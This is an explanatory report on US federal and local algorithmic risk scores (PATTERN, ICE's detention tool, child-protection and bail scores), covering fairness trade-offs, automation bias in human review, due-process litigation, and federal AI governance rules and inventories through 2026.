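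However, the reviews share a weakness with the tool, because both treat an arrest as a sign of reoffending. If 40 of 100 people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but police catch half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second, the records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%. A model that reproduces those rates will pass the test for neutrality, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. This problem is probably smaller for violent crime than for drug possession, which police mostly find by looking for it.

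### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Even with perfect records, a score usually can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. Suppose a prison system releases 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second reoffend. A tool labels some people high risk, including 80% of the reoffenders in each group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
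| Reoffended, labeled high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Reoffended, not labeled | 10 | 4 |
| Did not reoffend, labeled high risk | 10 | 4 |
| Did not reoffend, not labeled | 40 | 76 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool is fair in one sense, because a high-risk label means an 80% chance of reoffending in both groups. But it looks biased to people in the first group who did not reoffend, because they were four times as likely to get the label as people in the second group who did not reoffend.

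The agency could equalize the false positive rates by labeling 16 of the second group's 80 non-reoffenders high risk instead of four. The label would then be right for only 16 of the 32 people labeled high risk in that group, or 50%, compared with 80% in the first. This would make the tool worse for the second group without helping anyone in the first.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relationship in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then

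false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of reoffenders caught.

If precision and the share caught are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless precision is perfect or the tool catches nobody. Better data can shrink the gap by raising precision, but no choice of threshold removes the conflict.

PATTERN's reviews mainly test the first kind of fairness, whether a score means the same thing for everyone, which is useful to an official who has to interpret a score. A prisoner who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about the second kind, which measures the chance that someone like him will wrongly lose early release. A statistical review can't settle which matters more, because that is a question of values, but it can report both figures so that Congress and the public know what they are accepting.

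### Are scores better than unaided judgment?

Without a score, officials would still have to predict who will flee or reoffend, and people are not very good at it. In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgments of health and behavior with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did clearly better in only a few studies.

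The best-known evidence on detention comes from New York City's courts. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using a machine-learning model to decide which defendants to release before trial could have cut the number jailed by up to 42% without more defendants missing court. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, a problem called selective labels, so the researchers started with the most lenient judges' decisions and used the model to choose which of the released defendants to jail as well. The result is a simulation, and real judges might overrule the model in ways that erase the gain.

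This evidence supports scores that analysts have fitted to outcomes and then tested. PATTERN is one of these, though the reservations about arrests still apply. No comparable work on ICE's detention tool is public, so the evidence for tested formulas isn't a reason to trust it.

Supporters also argue that scores make officials more consistent and their decisions easier to inspect. ICE's experience supports the claim about inspection better than the claim about consistency. Supervisors in different offices continued to apply local policies, but Evans and Koulish could trace how ICE had changed its standards because the points were written down. Hausman could measure the effect of the 2017 change because it happened everywhere on one day. If thousands of officers had quietly become stricter, researchers would have had a much harder time working out why. Central control is also a danger, because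 a single edit to the program changed the advice given to officers across the country.

Critics object that a score reduces a person to a few recorded facts. PATTERN, for example, has no item for whether a prisoner has a job waiting or a sister who will take him in. An official can consider these facts, but may also be swayed by the prisoner's accent or manner. Letting officials depart from a score only if they give written reasons would keep some of the benefits of both scores and human judgment, provided someone reviews the reasons and checks how those cases turn out.

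A prediction also doesn't determine the right response. If a model predicts that someone is likely to miss an immigration hearing, ICE could detain them, send a reminder or help with transport. The Hurricane Score estimated who would abscond, but not whether an ankle monitor or a text message would make that person more likely to stay in touch.

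## Could officials or the people scored catch a wrong score?

When critics warn about errors, agencies usually reply that a person makes the final decision, as DHS did about the Hurricane Score. That person is a safeguard only if they can spot wrong scores without overruling too many correct ones. Otherwise the people scored have to find the errors themselves, and they often don't know that they have been scored.

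### Trusting a score too much or too little

Automation bias can lead an official to act on a computer's bad advice or to miss a problem that the computer also missed. An examiner might refuse a claim with a high fraud score even though the file contains valid receipts, or overlook a suspicious claim because the software didn't flag it. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the design of the software and whether the user has to answer for mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

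The effect can be large even among experts. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often, but the radiologists could have checked each suggestion against the image in front of them.

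People also ignore good advice from algorithms, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

Either habit can make human review worse than no review. Suppose a score is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. An official corrects 60 of the 100 but also overrules 10% of the 900 correct scores. That fixes 60 cases and spoils 90, so 130 decisions are now wrong instead of 100. If *e* is the share of scores that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong scores the official corrects and *f* the share of correct scores the official overrules, review reduces the number of errors only if

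*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

For review to reduce errors in this example, the official would have to overrule fewer than 6.7% of the correct scores. If only 2% of scores were wrong, the limit would be 1.2%, so a more accurate tool is harder to improve through review.

Officials may also accept the advice they already agree with. *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock policing system, found that Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their own judgment, and that explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers might reject some bad advice, but a fair tool would do little to correct their prejudices. An agency also can't count on reviewers to correct a prejudiced tool. In an experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2025), personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed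 to be fair.

### Judges and social workers with real scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings at which a judge would see a risk score. The score used age and criminal history, and came with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a promise to return. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 hearings. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the hearings where the judge saw it and in 69.9% of those where the judge did not. A high match rate alone therefore doesn't show that the judge deferred to the recommendation.

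Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following every recommendation would have led to worse decisions, mainly by requiring bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The judge was therefore a check on a harsh tool. The trial involved only one judge, so others might respond differently.

Sentencing judges also depart from scores often, and not always for good reasons. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment after judges began using the scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, adds that these judges tended to depart from the recommendations toward longer sentences for Black defendants. The review also describes a study of 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the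 algorithm. Those judges paid more attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though such addresses predicted little.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether officials notice wrong scores. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. From August 2016 they had a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children. The fault made some of the scores they saw too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

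The workers caught many of the errors. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Their judgment seems to have been good, because more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

Workers were less successful when the score was too high. The software marked the cases it scored as highest-risk for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They still investigated 57% of the cases marked by mistake. That was lower than the 66% rate for all marked cases, which shows that they had some ability to spot the errors.

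Two randomized trials in child protection found that scores helped. One of them, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), studied 4,681 cases in a county where teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate. In a randomly chosen set of these cases, the teams could look up a score that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in those cases, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before.

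The teams considered more than the score when deciding which children to investigate. Their notes suggest that the score saved them time looking up a family's history, so they could discuss what had changed and whether a visit would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have alone. They also found signs of smaller gaps in harm between racial and income groups, but these estimates were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

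*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County in which supervisors were given a risk score. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

Unlike a claims examiner who sees a score and a short summary, the social workers had information that the model lacked, such as the caller's account, and could look up the original records. In Allegheny County, many had also done the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people hired later might not be as good at spotting wrong scores. These studies show that review can work under good conditions, but none took place in a federal agency, so they don't establish that it works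 at the IRS or ICE. ICE's New York office, the defendant in *Velesaca v. Decker*, reportedly almost always followed its tool's recommendation.

### Can a rule requiring human review do harm?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a computer, but an agency can avoid that restriction by having someone approve the computer's choice. Another 14 stressed that officials were free to overrule the tool. The other seven called for "meaningful" review but did not define it precisely.

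Green first objects that people are bad at the oversight these policies require. Agencies adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

Green's second objection is that an agency can adopt a tool it would not trust without review if officials and the public believe that a reviewer will catch the errors. Its leaders can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. After a faulty face match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed the investigation and said that facial recognition had not failed. Green replies that the chief and the software companies had chosen to use an unreliable system.

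He finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing if they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and judicial discretion doesn't establish that the score is good enough to justify those changes.

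Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works. The agency would then have to open the justification to public review and get approval before using the tool.

The child-protection trials partly answer Green's first objection, since officials with a score did better than officials without one. *Man and machine* also found no sign that judges relied too heavily on scores, and in one study the scores' influence declined over time. But judges are independent and used to defending their decisions, while an examiner with a daily quota has less freedom to disagree. The trials also support Green's remedy, because they are the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. They don't address his second objection, because a tool that works well in one county doesn't stop another agency from using human review to excuse a bad tool. Agencies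 answer questions about training and appeals in the annual inventories, but their answers can't show whether reviewers catch errors.

Review also takes staff. Suppose an agency has 10 employees to review 45,000 flagged cases a year, and each has 1,500 hours for the work. They can spend 20 minutes on each case. If the agency cuts four of them, the other six have 12 minutes per case, and a reviewer who needs 15 minutes to read the file will have to rely on the score more often.

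On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted continuously monitored AI agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back. Rojas was talking about IT and network security, not benefits or risk scores, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended human review at the same event. Still, an agency that has lost staff faces the same pressure to drop human review when it handles claims.

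### Cases that no official sees

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes can correct only the cases they see, and reviewers may never get to a case near the bottom of a queue.

In Allegheny County, workers handled every call, so they could overrule low scores as well as high ones. They investigated about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores. IRS staff review only the highest-scoring returns, so they have no similar chance to catch a return whose score is too low.

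An auditor who checks only the overall investigation rate can also miss a score's effect on which cases get investigated. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it introduced the tool, because it investigated as many as its staff could handle. But the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose recalculated score was in the mandatory range, so it had to fall among lower-scoring cases.

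### Due process and the Idaho budget formula

The Constitution forbids the federal government and the states from taking away a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". Benefits a person already receives count as property. Due process generally requires the government to tell the person what it intends to do and why, and to give them a fair chance to object.

Courts decide how much process a person is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much it would burden the government. The Court decided that the Social Security Administration could stop a man's payments before giving him a full hearing, because he could present his case in writing first and have a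 hearing later. A tool's error rate matters under this test, so a claimant is at a disadvantage if the agency has never measured it.

The best-known case about a benefits formula is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which challenged how Idaho set yearly Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Medicaid is the health program for people with low incomes that states run partly with federal money. Some people's budgets fell sharply, and the notices they received did not properly explain why. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The lawsuit showed that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its past records because of errors and gaps, then fitted the formula to the rest.

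In 2016 a federal district court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. It required the state to test the formula regularly and give people the information they needed to challenge their budgets. The case shows that a right to appeal is of little use if the notice contains only a new total. Someone who knows that the formula counted them as living with family, when they live alone, can challenge that specific error.

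Claimants can also use disability law. In *Waskul*, a Michigan case, a federal appeals court considered benefit cuts that put disabled people at risk of having to live in institutions. DREDF's *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People's Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021) describes the ruling as one of the first appeals court rulings to apply the federal rule against unnecessary institutionalization to tools of this kind.

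These cases have limited force against federal agencies. A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and an appeals court's ruling binds only the lower courts in its region. Some of the claims also rested on laws about how states must run Medicaid. The constitutional principle applies to federal agencies too, but Idaho was cutting benefits people already had, whereas many federal scores only set the order of a queue or choose people to investigate. A court may decide that such a score has not itself taken anything away.

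### How benefit systems fail in court

Gules-Guctas's *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* examines 71 federal and state court dockets about disability, unemployment and food benefits, and traces the errors to flawed data, bad design choices and the limits of what a computer system can do. Each can keep a program from applying the law as written. For example, the law might let an unemployed person keep their benefits if they had "good cause" for missing an appointment. A program that records only attendance would treat someone who was in the hospital the same as someone who overslept, even if all its data were correct.

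Gules-Guctas concludes that these errors are a systemic problem that agencies can't solve by fixing one complaint at a time. But the dockets can't show how common the errors are, because they include only people who sued and leave out those who gave up or never suspected that the computer was wrong. An earlier study, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), found that claimants tended to see a wrong automated decision as an anomaly, and that getting it corrected depended on their persistence and on whether they could bring a due process claim.

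### Reasons that a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that governs how most federal agencies make decisions, generally requires an agency that denies a written request to briefly state its reasons. "Your score was 83" would be a poor reason because the person could not tell which fact to dispute. "You reported no earnings for 2024, but your employer reported $18,000" would be much more useful, even if a model found the discrepancy.

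The same law lets courts overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and sensibly explained how they led to its decision, not whether a different decision would have been better. An agency therefore doesn't need a perfect model, but it could lose if it ignored evidence that the model was unreliable or relied on a factor Congress had told it not to consider.

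Courts normally judge the decision on the agency's own record, which may leave out the score's influence. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* points out that software can also shape which information enters that record. If a screen has boxes for three medical conditions, an examiner may never write down a fourth. A judge who reads the file will then see only the evidence that fits the decision.

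### Correcting a record under the Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to giving people a right to accurate data. When a federal agency uses records to make a decision about someone, it must keep them accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair. People can generally ask to see their records and have mistakes corrected, and can sue if the agency refuses. To win damages for an inaccurate record, they must show that it harmed them and that the agency acted intentionally or willfully, which is hard to prove if neglect caused the error.

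The Act has stricter rules for some computer matching, where an agency compares its records with another agency's to check who qualifies for benefits. Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a match, it must generally verify the information independently and give the person notice and time to respond. These rules require more of the reviewer than signing the decision.

The exemptions cover many of the agencies that use scores:

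- Agencies whose main work is criminal law enforcement can exempt certain records from the duty of accuracy and from people's rights to see and correct them. The Bureau of Prisons has done this for its central inmate records, so prisoners generally can't use the Act to correct the facts behind a PATTERN score.
- Tax law bars people from using the Act's correction and lawsuit provisions to dispute whether they owe tax.
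- The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out many of the people whom ICE scores.

The exemptions are meant to stop suspects from reading an investigator's file and then destroying evidence or threatening a witness. But the reason for exempting a whole set of records often doesn't apply to every fact in it. Prisoners, for example, already know their own age and which courses they have completed.

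### Why courts seldom review a decision to investigate

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs in executions because the agency had not approved the drugs for that purpose. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because the agency has to decide how to spend its limited resources and which cases it is likely to win. Congress can make such decisions reviewable by giving the agency clear instructions.

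The case was about a refusal to act, but similar reasoning makes courts reluctant to question an agency's choice of whom to investigate. The Administrative Procedure Act also generally allows lawsuits only over final decisions, and an investigation usually isn't one. The person can challenge a fine or tax bill later, but the court often won't review why they were selected. The Tax Court, for example, generally decides whether someone owes the tax and won't examine why the IRS chose to audit them. Someone whose audit ends with no change may have spent weeks finding receipts but has no bill to challenge.

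The Constitution forbids an agency to choose targets because of their race. But a person who claims an agency did so normally has to prove that it meant to discriminate, which usually means finding similar people of another race whom it didn't target. A large racial gap in audit rates is probably not enough if the agency had no record of race, as at the IRS. The IRS also holds most of the data needed to compare similar taxpayers.

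### A secret model and a model too complex to explain

A model can be hard to challenge because the agency keeps it secret or because nobody can follow how it reaches a score. The IRS keeps its discriminant function secret, but the function is simple enough that anyone with the table of points could work out why a return scored high. A random forest would be hard to follow even if an agency published every tree.

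An agency can disclose a model without making it public. If the agency worries that people will game the model, a judge can let the scored person's lawyer and an expert examine it under an order not to share it. The agency can also tell people which facts it used about them without revealing how much weight each one carried. In the Idaho case, much of the problem was that people couldn't see the formula. Once the state handed it over, an expert was able to criticize it.

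Disclosing a model is not enough if it is too complex to understand. One option is to recalculate the score after changing a single fact. If a claimant's score falls from 83 to 40 when the agency corrects their work history, the error mattered, but if it falls only to 82, they need to look for another explanation. Nobody has to understand the whole model to run this test, but it doesn't show whether 40 is right, and fraudsters could repeat it to learn which facts affect the score. An agency could reduce that risk by limiting the test to people contesting a real decision.

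The officials who use a complex tool need to understand it too. The Patent Office tried a search tool called Sigma, built by its own staff, but it made only examiners with a computer science background more efficient, according to Jotwell, an online law journal. The office did not adopt it agency-wide. An agency can also use a simpler model, which may be less accurate. The final decisions may still be better if officials and the people scored can find more of the errors.

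## What checks did the government build, and have they worked?

The federal government has tried to control its algorithms mainly by making agencies describe them. These descriptions have become much more detailed since the first law requiring them passed in 1988, but they rarely show how often a tool is wrong. An agency can also avoid the strictest rules by deciding that a tool isn't risky enough to fall under them.

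### Computer matching and data mining

Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988 to control comparisons between sets of records, such as one agency's list of benefit recipients and another's payroll. The act requires an agency to verify a match before it cuts someone's benefits. The agencies must also sign an agreement that states the purpose of the match and the savings they expect. A board of senior officials at each agency has to approve the agreement, which lasts up to 18 months and can run for one more year.

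In 1993 GAO reported that the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 had done little to improve agencies' decisions about which matches to run, or the analyses behind those decisions. The act also has a narrow scope. It usually doesn't cover an agency that scores claims using only its own records, because that doesn't meet the legal definition of matching, and Congress exempted many matches done for tax and law enforcement purposes.

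A 2007 law requires agencies to report to Congress every year if they use data mining to look for signs of terrorism or crime. They must describe the technology and the data, assess how well the program works and explain how it affects privacy. Under this law, DHS had to describe its Automated Targeting System to Congress. But the law doesn't cover programs whose only purpose is to detect fraud, waste or abuse in a government program. That excludes Medicare's fraud models and would exclude many of the 24 such projects GAO counted in 2004.

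### Principles and inventories, 2020 to 2023

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. The order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2020), set nine principles for civilian agencies. For example, their AI had to be accurate, understandable to its users and regularly monitored. Each agency had to list its AI uses every year and check them against the principles. The agency then had 120 days to plan how to fix or retire any uses that fell short.

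The order was hard to enforce. Agencies only had to "strive" to carry out their plans, as far as their existing resources allowed, and it gave nobody outside the government a right to sue. It also did not cover independent regulators such as the SEC.

In June 2021 GAO published an AI accountability framework. It groups 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions to ask about each. Agencies don't have to follow it, but GAO can use it to audit them. After one such audit, GAO told DHS to document where its data came from, make sure the data was reliable and start verifying the entries in its AI inventory, and DHS agreed.

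Congress made the inventories a legal requirement in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, so a later president could not simply cancel them. The act also covers independent regulators, but its inventory requirement lasts only five years.

A month later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the laboratory that had tested face recognition, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An agency that follows it decides who is responsible for a tool, works out whom the tool could harm, tests it and acts on the results. The framework sets no maximum error rate, so two agencies could follow it and end up with tools of very different quality.

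### Required safeguards for the riskiest tools

OMB went further in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had until December 1 of that year to apply minimum practices to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. They had until October 15 to request an extension, according to Biometric Update. FedScoop reports that OMB approved five short extensions for DHS.

The Trump administration replaced that memorandum on April 3, 2025 and gave agencies another year. The new one, M-25-21, merged the two risk categories into "high-impact" AI. Formally titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), it requires seven practices for such AI:

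1. Test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects real-world results. If a vendor won't share its code or data, the agency must test the tool from the outside, for example by sending it queries.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, benefits, data, costs and possible harms. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
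3. Monitor the tool after deployment for harm, security problems and changes in its data or performance.
4. Train the people who operate it to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

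Most of these practices were already in M-24-10, the 2024 memorandum. It also had two requirements that have since been dropped: agencies had to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and let them choose a human instead where practicable. Dropping the notice requirement weakens the appeal process, because people who don't know about a score can't easily challenge it.

In its memorandum, OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact when they are a principal basis for a decision. The list includes risk assessments of prisoners, immigrants and patients, as well as fraud detection in government services. But an official can decide in writing that a listed use does not meet the definition. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a required practice, and limited pilots are exempt. The memorandum itself gives the public no rights, so a person can't sue an agency simply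 for skipping a test.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the seven practices or stop using the tool. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* sought answers from 28 agencies and found uneven results. The table shows the results for some of these agencies.

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
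| Labor | Said it had complied; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; withdrew four others from deployment |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
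| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and did not respond |

Some of the reclassifications look reasonable. For example, the two at the Energy Department were Microsoft Copilot products, which mostly help with office work. The last group's silence matters more because that group includes the departments responsible for PATTERN, the border systems and Medicare.

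DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact AI uses, updated its list of AI uses in July. FedScoop reports that Customs and Border Protection moved a mobile identity tool for travelers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. ICE changed the status of a license plate reader from deployed to pilot, although DHS had listed the reader as operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted its answers about the reader's safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".

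DHS's partial shutdown, which lasted more than 50 days, may explain some of the delay. But agencies had known since March 2024 that requirements like these were coming. Some agencies paused or retired tools because of the deadline. When a department posted nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept running tools without safeguards.

### Reserving random cases for people to decide

Neither memorandum requires an agency to find out how its staff would decide without the tool. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues proposed a method for this called benchmarking. An agency would have officials decide a random sample of cases without the tool, then compare those decisions with the ones officials made using it.

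Suppose an agency decides 40,000 benefit claims a year, and its examiners see a score for all but 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Independent experts then recheck those 1,000 claims and another 1,000 from the rest, without knowing which are which. They find 80 mistakes (8%) in the claims decided without the score and 120 (12%) in those decided with it.

Allowing for chance, the examiners' error rate is probably about 1 to 7 percentage points higher with the score than without it. If the difference is 4 points, the score leads to about 1,560 extra mistakes a year among the other 39,000 claims. The agency would still have to find out whether the model is poor or the examiners defer to it too much. The reserved cases would help with that too, because the score did not influence their labels.

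The method has drawbacks. If a score helps, people in the reserved sample lose that help, which few would accept for veterans at risk of suicide. Measuring rare outcomes requires very large samples. Examiners used to a score may have become worse at judging without one, which would make the tool look better than it is. An agency such as the SEC would learn little from the reserved cases unless its staff investigated them.

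No federal agency is publicly known to have adopted the proposal as a standing check. The IRS's random audits are much older and measure whether taxpayers comply, not whether a score helps auditors choose better. The trials in bail hearings and child protection cases came closer because they randomized whether officials saw a score, but they took place in county systems.

### How complete are the inventories?

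Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found that 76% of 220 agencies had no public AI inventory in 2022. Some of those agencies may have had no AI to list, but outsiders couldn't tell them apart from agencies that had ignored the order.

Even published inventories could be misleading. FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that’s a problem* found in 2023 that the Transportation Security Administration had left out its face recognition program. The housing department reported no AI, although the 2019 survey had found a prototype chatbot there. Agencies also compiled their inventories differently. Some asked every office for its AI uses, while the Small Business Administration searched its list of information systems. It reported no AI in the same month it announced AI for vetting loan applications.

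In December 2023 GAO published a fuller audit of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had submitted AI inventories, and 15 of those were incomplete or inaccurate. Some lacked required facts, such as whether a tool was already in use, and two listed tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and many were still open in mid-2024. DHS, for example, sent GAO a newer inventory, but GAO found it still had gaps.

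Nearly half of the agencies' plans for M-24-10 did not explain how the agency would make its inventory complete, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), cited by Das and colleagues.

The totals have grown quickly, but they are hard to compare.

| Inventory year | AI uses listed | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1,200 | GAO's audit of 20 agencies' lists |
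| 2023 | 710 | OMB's combined file |
| 2024 | 1,757 | OMB's first combined list, December 2024 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | OMB's later file |
| 2025 | 3,611 | OMB's combined file, April 2026 |

The two totals for 2024 come from different versions of the same inventory. OMB published the first in December 2024 and later replaced it with a fuller file that included late submissions. Some news reports compared 2025 with the first version and said that federal AI use had more than doubled, while others used the fuller file and put the increase at nearly 70%. The lower figure is better because its 2024 count is more complete.

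Much of that increase came from a change in reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it added research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51%. The inventories also count planned uses, pilots and retired tools. In GAO's 2022 data, agencies were using about 200 of the 1,200 listed uses.

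Agencies still leave tools out of their inventories. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the SBA's inspector general found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. GAO had found similar gaps in the IRS's internal list that March.

### Tools that left the top-risk category

The number of top-risk uses in the inventory rose from roughly 340 in 2024 to 430 in 2025, but their share fell from about 16% to 12%. NASA's additions were mostly low-risk research, which lowers the share, so the drop doesn't prove that agencies were relabeling their tools.

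Das and colleagues tracked tools from one year to the next to see whether agencies had changed their classifications. Many entries had no permanent identification number, so they matched them by title, description and bureau and reviewed the less certain pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had put 272 of these in a top-risk category in 2024.

| Classification in 2025 | Number of the 272 uses |
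|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 |
| Presumed high-impact, but the agency decided it was not | 16 |
| Not high-impact | 28 |

About one in six (44 of the 272) left the category, and 13 others moved up into it from the lower one. Brookings counted 32 departures, probably because it matched the entries differently.

An agency must explain why a tool that OMB presumes to be high-impact isn't. But it can move a tool straight to "not high-impact" without giving a reason, and this happened with 18 of the 28 tools. The required explanations were often formulaic. The whole 2025 inventory has 109 of them but only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, and that sentence merely restated the definition. One sentence might be correct for 32 similar tools, but a reader can't check that without knowing how officials use each one.

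PATTERN, the reoffending risk score for federal prisoners, shows how arbitrary these classifications can be. It appeared twice in the 2024 inventory, both times as rights-impacting. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs, whose research institute developed the tool, classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons, which uses it to help decide who can leave prison early, did not. The Bureau therefore didn't have to report on testing, training or appeals in the inventory. Outsiders learn about PATTERN's accuracy from its legally required reviews instead.

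Agencies have a lot of room to decide whether a tool meets the test of being a "principal basis" for a decision. According to FedScoop, DHS said that ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that produces address leads, did not meet the test because it only produced standardized addresses. Yet an address may be what an officer needs to find someone. SBA managers likewise said that their loan-fraud pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency promised a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

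Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether a tool is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be harder to evade, but it would cover many more tools, including some with little influence on the decision.

The government's personnel office, however, told agencies in August 2026 that AI for evaluating job applicants generally isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office assumes that officials will check the tool's output independently, but automation bias makes that less likely. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that an AI summary or recommendation could strongly affect who gets the job. He added that the high-impact label would require safeguards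 but still let agencies use such tools.

### Answers that changed or disappeared

Agencies often gave little detail about the tools that stayed in the high-impact category. They reported established operator training for only 18.1% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory. The Justice Department said training was in progress for all of its entries, and VA left the question blank. Nearly 45% of the entries left out the tool's potential impacts.

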